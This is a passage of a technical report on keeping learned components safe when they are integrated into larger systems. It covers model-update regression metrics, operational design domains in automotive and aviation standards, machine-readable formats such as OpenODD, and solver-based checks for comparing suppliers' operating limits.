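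Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe neatly. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

Developers should therefore let K grow with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. By the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The prediction closely fitted experiments over that range, though a plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The judge was again a model, so the rule still needs testing with human judges. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which using groups of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimisation.

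For an integrator, K is close to a written limit on how much the upstream model can change before the scorer's results stop being trustworthy.

### What works against harmful updates?

Version pinning, or staying on a fixed version of the upstream model, would have kept the email router working. Sculley and colleagues recommended it but warned that old copies go stale and cost money to maintain. With hosted models, pinning only delays the switch to a new version. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A single user query may pass through five prompts, from a safety check to formatting, and developers have to revalidate each one for the new model. Pinning also can't protect an integrator from faults in the provider's own systems.

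Backward-compatibility metrics compare two versions case by case. Suppose an old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and a new one on 840, with 100 cases newly right and 60 newly wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the newly wrong cases by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 6 percent. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 7.5 percent. *MUSCLE* (2024) argues for also counting changes from one wrong answer to another, since users get used to a model's behaviour.

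None of this would have caught the problem with the emails, where the negative flip rate could be zero. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that would have caught it: the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, such as from an automatic answer to human review. For the router, this share is 70 percent. But the statistic misses changes in an answer's content, so an integrator needs both kinds of metric.

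Suppliers can reduce negative flips during training, for example by making the new model imitate the old one, and *FlipGuard* (2024) lists several such methods. An integrator has fewer options. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. This fallback also discards correct new answers, so only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. No single warning signal worked best for every task and update.

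Joint regression tests run the whole system on a fixed set of cases before an update goes live. Cummaudo and colleagues repeatedly sent 331 images to a vision service and detected 1,054 substantial changes in confidence and 2,461 changes in the sets of labels. Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping tests by risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its threshold. In their trial with 25 prompts, newer Claude models had formatting failures, while database and login code stayed mostly stable.

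A set that small misses a lot. If an update breaks 5 percent of requests, 25 random test cases will all pass about 28 percent of the time. Results also vary by chance because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases, so a similar number of changes after an update may be due to chance. Partly for this reason, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that regression testing has to change fundamentally for language models. These studies show that joint tests find changes, but none measured whether integrators who use such tests have fewer failures in operation.

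Developers also have to retrain a chain of models from the upstream end, because each model learns from the output of the one before. A half-finished upgrade can be worse than none. Image search engines store a numerical code for each picture and compare it with the code of the user's query. In *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022), a new model that encoded the queries found the right pictures less often after it had re-encoded 20 percent of the collection than before it had re-encoded any. An integrator can avoid this by re-encoding the whole collection in the background and switching over once it is complete, but has to store two sets of codes in the meantime.

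## What does an operational design domain state in cars and aircraft?

Before they build or test anything, developers of automated cars and aircraft systems try to write down the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. This description is called an operational design domain (ODD). For a learned component, an ODD could supply part of the input specification that the training data leave out.

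### How the car industry describes roads

The term "operational design domain" comes from J3016, an SAE International standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, the system drives by itself under certain conditions, and a person has to take over when alerted. At level 4, the system has to reach a safe stop without help. A description of a system at either level is incomplete without those conditions. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes the standard's definition of the domain as the operating conditions under which the system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

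The standard ISO 34503:2023 provides a hierarchical list of attributes for writing such a statement. It has three main branches:

- Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, its lanes and junctions, tunnels and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, dust and smoke, light, and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle's own movement, including its speed.

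According to ISO (2023), the standard is mainly for levels 3 and 4, because a level 5 vehicle's domain would have no limits. The standard does not cover how a vehicle should monitor these attributes on the road.

Shakeri thinks the terminology is still too loose for safety work. J3016 doesn't define "operating condition", and the ISO list is really a taxonomy of the world in which vehicles drive, not of ODDs. An ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever engineers change a sensor. Shakeri therefore defines the operational domain as the attributes of the surroundings, and the ODD as the part of that domain for which engineers designed the system. An ODD can contain infinitely many situations, but its specification is a finite list of statements, each true or false at a given time and place.

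In Shakeri's example, the text describes a system for driving at up to 60 km/h on motorways where pedestrians are prohibited. The formal version requires that the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The formula therefore excludes driving at exactly 60 km/h, which the text allows, but this is easy to fix. A more serious difference is that pedestrians may be present even where they are prohibited, such as someone walking along the hard shoulder after their car has broken down. The text includes that situation in the domain, so the system has to cope with it, but the formula excludes it. Shakeri simplified the example on purpose, but two teams working from the two versions could build different systems.

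### Designed, target and current conditions

The ODD states what the supplier designed for. The target operational domain describes the conditions of the place and use that an integrator has in mind, and the current operational domain describes the conditions at one moment of operation. Suppose a bus company wants to use Shakeri's system on a ring road. With some invented details, the three domains might look like this:

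| Attribute | Designed | Target: ring road, all year | Current: Tuesday, 7:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| Light and weather | Daylight, dry or light rain | Day and night, rain, winter fog | Daylight, dry |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 100 km/h outside rush hour | 35 km/h |
| Pedestrians | None present | Prohibited | One on the hard shoulder |

The company can compare the first two columns before it buys anything. It would find that the system is unsuitable at night, in fog and outside rush hour, so it could limit the service to slow daytime traffic or choose another supplier. If both sides use the same attributes, software can do part of this comparison.

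Only the vehicle can compare current conditions with the ones it was designed for, and it has to do so continuously. If it detects the pedestrian, it can alert a driver to take over or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as stopping at the side of the road. But the sensors and models that have to recognise that a condition no longer holds may be the ones that the limit was meant to protect.

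### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo said it designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

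A dark signal was therefore inside the designed domain, and checking one junction at a time would have found nothing wrong. The frequency had changed, as with the machine-parts model. Suppose cars request help at one dark signal in twenty. A day with 20 dark signals then produces one request, and a day with 7,000 produces 350, most of them within a few hours. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The checks apparently relied on an unstated assumption about how many cars would need help at once.

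An ODD could state such a limit, for example the longest wait for remote help at which the cars may keep driving. The ISO list's connectivity entry wouldn't cover this, because a car can have a perfect connection while the remote staff are overloaded. All of this relies on Waymo's own account, which is good evidence of how the company designed its cars but weaker evidence of how much of the disruption the backlog caused.

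### From the aircraft down to the model

Car makers usually define an operational design domain (ODD) for the whole driving system. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain and uses "ODD" for the ML constituent (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). An ML constituent is one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. A car company's ODD and an aircraft company's ODD could therefore describe different layers of a system.

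Aircraft engineers already divide requirements among the layers of a design. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues extend this practice to operating conditions. They start with the conditions in which the aircraft has to fly and allocate all or some of them to a subsystem, then to an ML constituent, and finally to a model, so that each layer has its own operational design domain. The parameters typically describe the environment (such as temperature or wind), the aircraft's operation (such as altitude or pitch angle) and the system's health (such as whether it still has to work after a sensor fails). Where relevant, the description includes how often values occur as well as their range.

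Their example is a learned function for take-off. It uses two parameters, altitude and Mach number, which is speed relative to the speed of sound:

| Layer | Mach number | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Full flight envelope | Full flight envelope |
| Subsystem | Take-off part of the envelope | Take-off part of the envelope |
| ML constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
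| ML constituent, as operated with cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |

The model's domain stops at sea level because the developers have too little take-off data from below it. Like the limit on Ariane 5's horizontal bias, this limit is a by-product of how the supplier built the component. Amsterdam's main airport lies 11 feet below sea level, so the model would not be allowed to handle a take-off there. The constituent must still handle it, so its other software has to detect the altitude and pass the task to an alternative function, such as a conventional program.

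Heavy aircraft, such as cargo planes, can exceed the upper speed limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. A reader can't tell from the limit alone whether the designers meant to exclude these aircraft or forgot a requirement, in which case the airline will discover the omission in service.

### Data that only seems to belong inside

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data that a component can meet in operation by where it lies relative to the domain. The examples below are for the model in the take-off function:

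| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, and this can happen | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, but the combination is outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
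| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | The same point, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the stated domain, but should be outside | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

An input's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but ordinary for the constituent, whose domain extends further down. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the constituent. An infeasible corner case combines values that cannot occur together, such as an age of two years and a weight of 90 kilograms.

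Novelty is the most troublesome category. The take-off domain specifies only altitude and Mach number, so it rests on the unstated assumption that air temperature doesn't matter or will be the same as in the training data. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft flying at the same speed has a lower Mach number in warmer air. In the example, a take-off that should have been at Mach 0.3 produces the response for Mach 0.225. Both values are within the domain's limits, so a range check accepts them.

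The figures must be schematic, because temperature alone could change Mach 0.3 to 0.225 only if the air at 14,000 feet were about 190 °C. Smaller temperature differences still matter for take-off. If the air at that altitude is 25 °C warmer than standard, it is about 9 percent thinner, which reduces lift and engine thrust, so the aircraft needs a longer runway. A model trained only on data from cool days cannot learn this effect from altitude and Mach number.

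An inlier can look the same to the model as a novelty, but its cause is a wrong value in a complete list of parameters. The point at 20,000 feet is outside the take-off domain, but if a scaling error in the software removes a zero, the model receives 2,000 feet and produces a control value for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against an independent input. A second altimeter with its own software would show this discrepancy, but it would not help detect novelty, because both altimeters would correctly report 14,000 feet. The diagnostic pattern that Ariane 5's on-board computer read as flight data was close to an inlier.

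Monitoring may not detect novelty. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if engineers could detect novelty at run time, they would already have included the relevant feature among the domain's parameters, and the data would no longer count as novelty. This seems a little too strong. Aircraft already measure air temperature, for example, so the missing value may be available on board even though nobody connected it with the model. The argument holds for a monitor that checks only the stated parameters. Kaakai and colleagues add that the system can sometimes catch the effect if the model's output goes out of range. Otherwise, the main protection is to look for missing parameters during development and to study data from service.

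A domain can also be too small. The written limits make the cargo aircraft at Mach 0.45 an outlier, although it should be nominal. This mistake is easier to find, because a range check rejects the aircraft and somebody is likely to complain. If a domain is too large because it lacks a parameter, no check rejects the input and the component gives an answer. A domain that listed only day and night, for example, would accept every foggy image from the pedestrian detector at the depot.

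### Aviation's rules at the end of 2026

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sets objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. One objective, which Werner and colleagues quote, is to define the parameters of the ML constituent's ODD and trace them to the corresponding parameters of the whole system's operational domain. This helps an integrator find parameters that appear at one level but not the other. It can't reveal a parameter that is missing from both, such as temperature in the take-off example. EASA doesn't prescribe a method. Werner and colleagues proposed one based on tables and applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. Their ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, though this doesn't show that it included every parameter that matters.

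The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA took the first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published proposal NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but it had not appeared by September.

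On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", where a person may be absent during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) recommended asking applicants early what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are and what the system should not be used for.

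The technical details are likely to come from an industry standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have worked on it together since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation authority, mentions about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target of June 2026 for publication. The two bodies missed that target, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

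The draft presented in 2025 covers only models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and don't keep learning after release. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than C, with corresponding limits for air traffic systems on the ground. This is sensible caution, but it means the first issue will offer no method for the most critical functions, such as those where a model's failure might directly cause a crash. A second issue is meant to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

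### Conditions and pixels

A list of road or weather conditions does not describe the numbers that an image model receives. "Motorway, daylight, dry" covers a clear view at noon, a low sun shining straight into the camera, and a picture taken through a dirty lens. The model's inputs may be very different in these three cases, even though a person would recognise the same road in each. A model may also fail to distinguish a wet road at night from a dry one if it has not learned the difference.

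One response is to add parameters that describe the image more directly. Kaakai and colleagues mention brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors, all of which software can measure. This narrows the gap, but someone still has to know which properties of an image matter. A limit on resolution would have excluded the pixelated photographs on which D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers diverged, but someone would have had to think of pixelation to set that limit.

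The list is still useful for deciding which data to collect. EASA's guidance expects test data to cover the whole ODD but doesn't say how to demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose dividing each parameter into intervals and counting the combinations of intervals, or cells, that occur in the data. They tried this on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close.

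VerticalCAS has five inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals or values gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduced this number in two steps:

- They ignored the previous advice and assumed that the intruder flies level. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.
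- They removed encounters that could not become dangerous. If their own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, it can cover 533 feet in 10 seconds. They count a vertical distance of less than 100 feet as a near-collision, so a level intruder more than 633 feet above or below is harmless at that point. They also removed cases in which the two aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 cells.

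The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these rows fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant cells, or 2.6 percent. The earlier work hadn't aimed for coverage, so the low figure is not very surprising, but nobody could have inferred it from the number of rows alone. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety. This is true only if the intruder flies level. An aircraft descending away from an intruder above it is safe if the intruder stays level, but not if the intruder is descending faster. Restoring the intruder's vertical speed would increase the 192,000 cells to more than 6 million, before removing the harmless ones. The intruder's level flight is therefore an operating condition, and a certificate based on full coverage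 of the smaller table would have to state it.

A cell counts as covered once it contains a single example, so, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, coverage doesn't show that the model works under those conditions. They add that covering the stated parameters doesn't guarantee coverage of the features the model uses internally, where quite different inputs may end up close together.

Both limits are more serious for cameras than for VerticalCAS, which doesn't take pixels as input. All the images of a foggy night belong to one cell, and testing one of them provides little evidence about the rest. To measure the error rate in a cell to within 5 percentage points, a tester may need up to about 385 random images. For ten conditions at three levels each, measuring every cell could take about 23 million labelled images, so developers would have to concentrate on the cells that are common or dangerous.

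To choose which combinations to test, developers need to know how often each one occurs in the target domain. Stefani and colleagues give every cell the same weight, so a situation that pilots meet every week counts as much as one that nobody has ever reported. They would allow developers to leave out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. Werner and colleagues want the ODD of an ML constituent to include the distributions of its parameters as well as their ranges. An integrator could then see that a supplier had tested plenty of night images but expected them to be much rarer than they are at the depot.

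## Can software check one supplier's operating limits against another's?

An engineer can compare two operational design domains by eye if each has four or five attributes. The full domain of an automated vehicle may have more than a hundred, written by several teams and revised with every new version. Software can compare domains of that size, but only if both suppliers write their limits in a form it can read.

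The best-known common format is OpenODD, from ASAM, a non-profit standards association whose members include car makers, suppliers, tool vendors and research institutes. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, with Volkswagen and two large suppliers, Bosch and Denso, among its authors.

### What an OpenODD file contains

OpenODD starts from a data model in UML, a standard notation for showing how data is related. A company can store the same domain in YAML (a plain-text format that pairs names with values), in a table such as a spreadsheet, or in OpenSCENARIO DSL, and translate between them. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a language for describing driving tests, so engineers can use it to write both a domain and its test scenarios. The data model also covers target and current domains.

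Each domain groups its rules into modules and refers to a taxonomy, which lists the attributes and their possible values. *Define an ODD Module*, a tutorial in Cognisarc's *OpenODD DSL Documentation* for an OpenODD editor, shows how to write a module. The user names the module, switches it on, and adds sections that include or exclude conditions. All the conditions in a section must hold if its operator is AND, and at least one must hold if it is OR. Each condition compares an attribute with a value and, where necessary, a unit. Modules can contain other modules, so separate teams can write the weather and road limits.

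### If a file doesn't mention fog

Suppose a supplier's file for a pedestrian detector doesn't mention fog. The concept paper for OpenODD, which ASAM (2022) published three years before the standard, describes two ways to read this. In restrictive mode, anything in the taxonomy that the file doesn't mention is outside the domain, while in permissive mode it is inside.

ASAM's concept paper recommends restrictive mode as the overall default, while allowing individual statements to include or exclude conditions. One reason is that no taxonomy lists every condition in the world, and engineers are unlikely to have designed a system for the unlisted ones. The paper also advises giving numerical limits in either mode, because a blank permissive file could otherwise imply that a car of normal width can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide.

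The released standard's requirements are less clear. ASAM's summary of version 1.0.0 mentions rules for inclusion and exclusion but not the two modes. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes the modes as part of OpenODD but cites the concept paper for them. Companies that exchange files should probably agree on a default in writing.

Restrictive mode is safer for a supplier. The take-off model had no limit for air temperature, although temperature affects take-off. If the taxonomy includes temperature, a restrictive file that omits it excludes every take-off, since the air always has some temperature, so the supplier would have to add a range before anyone could use the model. With the same omission in a permissive file, the supplier would in effect be claiming that the model works at any temperature. If the taxonomy lacks temperature,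 software can't check it in either mode.

For an integrator's target domain, the safe default is the opposite, which is to include everything that its author hasn't ruled out. If the target is restrictive and the integrator forgets to list fog, the software treats fog as absent and approves a detector that can't handle it. In ASAM's example, the only road users that a city rules out are lorries, so an automated vehicle has to handle cyclists there. The vehicle fails the check because its own domain excludes cyclists, and also because the city has dense traffic, fog and snow.

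### Three checks by hand

Here is an invented domain for the pedestrian detector, and a target domain for the depot, in a simplified notation modelled on the YAML form:

```
supplier_domain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    light: >= 5 lux
    visibility: >= 200 m
    rain: <= 5 mm/h
    speed: <= 30 km/h
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - fast_in_dim_light

fast_in_dim_light:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    light: < 50 lux
    speed: > 15 km/h

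target_domain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    light: >= 10 lux
    visibility: >= 100 m
    rain: <= 4 mm/h
    speed: <= 20 km/h
```

The supplier's domain is consistent if at least one situation satisfies all its rules. A vehicle driving at 20 km/h in 1,000 lux, with 500 metres' visibility and no rain, satisfies them, so this domain is consistent. If another team added a module that required speeds above 40 km/h, no situation could satisfy both speed rules, and the domain would be empty.

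The supplier's domain contains the target only if it includes every situation in the target. Here it doesn't, because the target includes a visibility of 150 metres, which is outside the supplier's domain. The integrator could decide to stop its vehicles whenever visibility drops below 200 metres, and change the target accordingly. Each of the target's four ranges would then lie within the supplier's range, but the check would still fail because the target allows 20 km/h in 20 lux, which the supplier excludes as too fast for dim light. Comparing the attributes one at a time misses this. The integrator would also need to limit speed to 15 km/h when the light is below 50 lux.

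The current situation (20 lux, 300 metres' visibility, 1 mm/h of rain and a speed of 12 km/h) is inside the supplier's domain. If the vehicle speeds up to 18 km/h, it leaves the domain, although it is still well below the general limit of 30 km/h.

### Leaving the checks to a solver

Each check asks whether any situation can make a certain formula true. Write D for the supplier's rules, T for the target's rules and S for the current readings:

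- The domain is consistent if D can be true.
- The domain contains the target if "T and not D" can't be true.
- The current situation is inside the domain if "S and not D" can't be true.

A program called an SMT solver can answer such questions. It either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the second check fails, the solver gives a counterexample, such as 20 lux and 20 km/h, which the integrator can show the supplier.

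Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, automated part of this. Their tool reads a domain and a current situation from YAML files, translates both into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, and passes them to the Z3 solver. In their example, a parking assistant supports curved parking areas longer than 12 metres. It doesn't support surfaces with puddles or snow if the area is on the road's shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The current situation is a snow-covered, curved area 13 metres long on the shoulder. Z3 finds that this situation can't satisfy all the domain's rules, so it is outside the domain.

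The result can depend on which module the user chooses to check. If the user selects only the module of supported conditions, the same snowy area passes.

A missing reading can also cause a wrong approval. VeriODD checks whether "S and D" can be true, which gives the same answer as the third formula above when S contains every reading. If the surface reading is missing, the solver can choose any surface, such as a dry one, and the situation passes. Checking whether "S and not D" can be true is safer, because the solver can then choose snow and the check fails.

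Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests that compare the tool's translations with the expected output. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against one domain with 6 variables and another with 1,000. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as expected, since the tool starts a new solver for each. These results suggest that the translation works and that large files are manageable, but they provide no evidence that a domain's limits are right for the component.

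VeriODD has no built-in check of whether one domain contains another, which an integrator needs to know before buying a component. Adding the check should be fairly easy because it requires only one more formula.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on preventing mistakes when people write the files that define these domains. Apple developed the Pkl language for configuring software. A template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default value, and Pkl rejects a file that breaks these rules. It can then export the domain to YAML or other common formats. In the paper's template for roads, a lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the person writing the file must choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic.

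Their domains are restrictive, but the template fills in a default value when the author doesn't mention an attribute, such as 2.7 metres for lane width. An integrator who receives the exported file can't tell whether the supplier chose that value or never thought about lane width. For attributes that affect safety, it seems better to have no default, so that the author has to enter a value.

### Combining several components

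When one component feeds another, every output the upstream component can produce must lie within the downstream component's domain. For example, if one model estimates distances of up to 200 metres and the braking software accepts distances of up to 150, a program can find the mismatch by comparing the two numbers. The rule must also cover outputs produced during a failure, such as the diagnostic pattern from Ariane 5's inertial unit.

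Few chains of speech and language models can strictly satisfy this rule. A speech recogniser can output almost any sequence of words, and no developer has shown that a translation model works on all of them. The integrator can only test the translation model on a sample of the recogniser's transcripts, which gives statistical evidence about typical outputs but no guarantee about the rest.

Components in one system also share their surroundings, so if all of them have to work at once, the system's domain includes only the conditions that every component's domain includes. Suppose three components each cover 95 percent of the situations on a route. If they all exclude the same 5 percent, such as fog, the system also covers 95 percent. If each excludes a different 5 percent, such as fog, heavy rain and low sun, the system covers 100 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 85 percent. The integrator can't tell which case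 applies from the percentages alone and also needs the three domains and a record of conditions on the route.

If components can stand in for one another, the system needs only one of them to be inside its domain, so their domains can be combined. ASAM's concept paper combines a motorway domain, with speeds up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and an urban domain, with speeds up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. The combined domain has to keep each limit attached to its road type, because merging the lists attribute by attribute would allow 130 km/h on an urban road in the rain.

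*Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* describes a method for switching between such components, which Torens, Schirmer and Durak developed at the German Aerospace Center. One example is a drone with two models for detecting people on the ground, one trained on images from low altitude and the other on images from high altitude. A new model covering both altitudes would have to go through much of the certification process again, so the drone keeps the two existing models and switches between them.

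At each step, their method lists every state the system could reach next. It then switches on the smallest set of components whose domains together cover those states, so that at least one active component is inside its domain whichever state comes next, if a suitable component exists. Suppose the drone has three altimeters and three possible next states. If one altimeter's domain includes all three states, running that one is enough. Otherwise, two or more may have to run at once.

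Their landing example also shows why comparing altitude ranges alone isn't enough. The laser altimeter works from 0 to 30 metres and needs more than 40 percent battery. The GPS-based altimeter works from 15 to 1,000 metres and needs more than 20 percent. The altitude ranges overlap, but a drone that descends below 15 metres with 35 percent battery is outside both altimeters' domains. A solver could find this gap before the flight.

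The guarantee depends on a correct list of possible next states and on components that switch on instantly. Torens and colleagues also assume that all the domains use the same parameters, which is harder to arrange when the components come from different companies.

### Use in industry

Volkswagen is the clearest public example. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports that its affiliate MOIA America uses OpenODD for the ID Buzz, an electric van with driving systems from other companies. Volkswagen is testing the vans in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. The company has its own taxonomy and a set of tools that validate modules and connect them to test scenarios and requirements. Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) lists a workshop, led by Volkswagen's Andreas Richter, that teaches engineers to assemble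 one specification from parts written by many teams.

Exchanging files would be especially useful here because Volkswagen builds the van and another company supplies the driving system. But Iggulden doesn't mention any supplier delivering its domain to Volkswagen as an OpenODD file. Rafie and colleagues came closer when they ran VeriODD on a car manufacturer's files and reported that it worked as intended. However, the researchers can't share the files because of a confidentiality agreement, and they didn't check a supplier's limits against a manufacturer's target. There is therefore very little public evidence that companies use the format with one another. ASAM's 2022 announcement instead emphasised exchanges between manufacturers and the authorities who decide whether a vehicle may drive in their area.

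China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025 covers the state of the vehicle and the people in it as well as the surroundings. According to *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, the website of the open-source project OpenODC, there are 144 elements in seven categories. A manufacturer marks each element as permitted or not, and describes how the system hands over or stops when it meets a condition that isn't permitted.

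The Chinese standard has no machine-readable form, and OpenODC reports that each manufacturer uses its own format and terms. The project has written a machine-readable format and can compare up to four declarations side by side. It also accepts declarations that volunteers compile from owner's manuals, but these may be less exact than the manufacturers' internal limits. A mapping to the international taxonomy in ISO 34503 is planned but not finished, so software can't yet compare a Chinese declaration directly with a European one.

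### What a passed check can miss

Two companies can both use the OpenODD format and still define their terms differently, because OpenODD works with any taxonomy. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, rain is heavy if more than 5 millimetres fall per hour and the drops are larger than 1 millimetre. If one company uses that definition and another sets the limit at 10 millimetres per hour, "no heavy rain" means different things in their files.

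The same word can refer to different things. In ASAM's comparison, the city's speed limit of 60 km/h describes the traffic that a vehicle has to cope with, while the vehicle's limit of 50 km/h describes how fast it can drive itself. A program that compared the two numbers would report a conflict where there may be none. It also couldn't determine whether the vehicle meets the city's requirement of coping with traffic at 60 km/h.

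*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare two domains without shared parameters. It treats them as similar if the data they generate cover the same outputs. The paper acknowledges that this ignores differences in meaning, so a range of 0 to 2 metres could match a range of 0 to 2 seconds. An integrator would still need a person to compare the definitions.

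The vehicle must also be able to measure each attribute while driving. A limit on raindrop size is little use without a sensor for it. Maps can supply some fixed attributes. According to a Volkswagen talk at Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo, the limits they support depend on whether the data describe whole roads or single lanes. Measurement errors also reduce the usable domain. If a visibility reading can be 20 metres too high, the depot's vehicles should stop at a reading of 220 metres to respect the 200-metre limit.

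Some limits are hard to write as a short list of rules. The safe landing speed of an aircraft depends on weather and visibility, and experts may not be able to specify how in advance. Christensen and colleagues instead derive the domain from recorded situations. Each recorded situation gives nearby situations a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. If two recorded situations give a new one scores of 0.5 and 0.4, its combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. The new situation is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a set threshold. The method can follow curved boundaries, but the result will be harder for people to review than a list of limits.

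Their method merges nearly identical records and keeps a count of them as evidence. The count doesn't affect the domain's shape, so a situation recorded once can extend the domain as far as one recorded 10,000 times.

Most domains don't state how often each condition occurs, so a passed check can be misleading. Night images are much more common at the depot than in the supplier's test, but if both domains include day and night, all three checks pass. ASAM's concept paper treats probabilities as optional, and Skoglund and colleagues note that an author could add them to a Pkl file. The supplier would also have to add the detector's accuracy for each condition. With those figures and the depot's expected mix of day and night, software could calculate the detector's overall accuracy there and compare it with the integrator's minimum.

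## Can a model tell that an input is outside its range?

The depot's vehicles can respect a visibility limit of 200 metres only if something measures visibility while they drive. Engineers call checks made during operation "run-time monitoring". One kind compares sensor readings with written limits. Another compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. The third, out-of-distribution detection, scores each input by how much it differs from the training data.

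Checks on named conditions are the easiest to understand, because an operator can see which limit the vehicle has crossed. But they miss any condition that nobody listed or no sensor measures, such as a dirty lens.

### Testing a batch

Batch monitoring usually starts with a schema, which lists the fields each record should have, their types and their permitted values. The software then compares summary statistics, such as averages and the share of missing entries. This can reveal a switch from kilograms to pounds, since the average weight of a hundred adults might jump from 80 to 176.

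A two-sample test compares whole distributions. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, let F(v) be the share of a sample with a value of at most v. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

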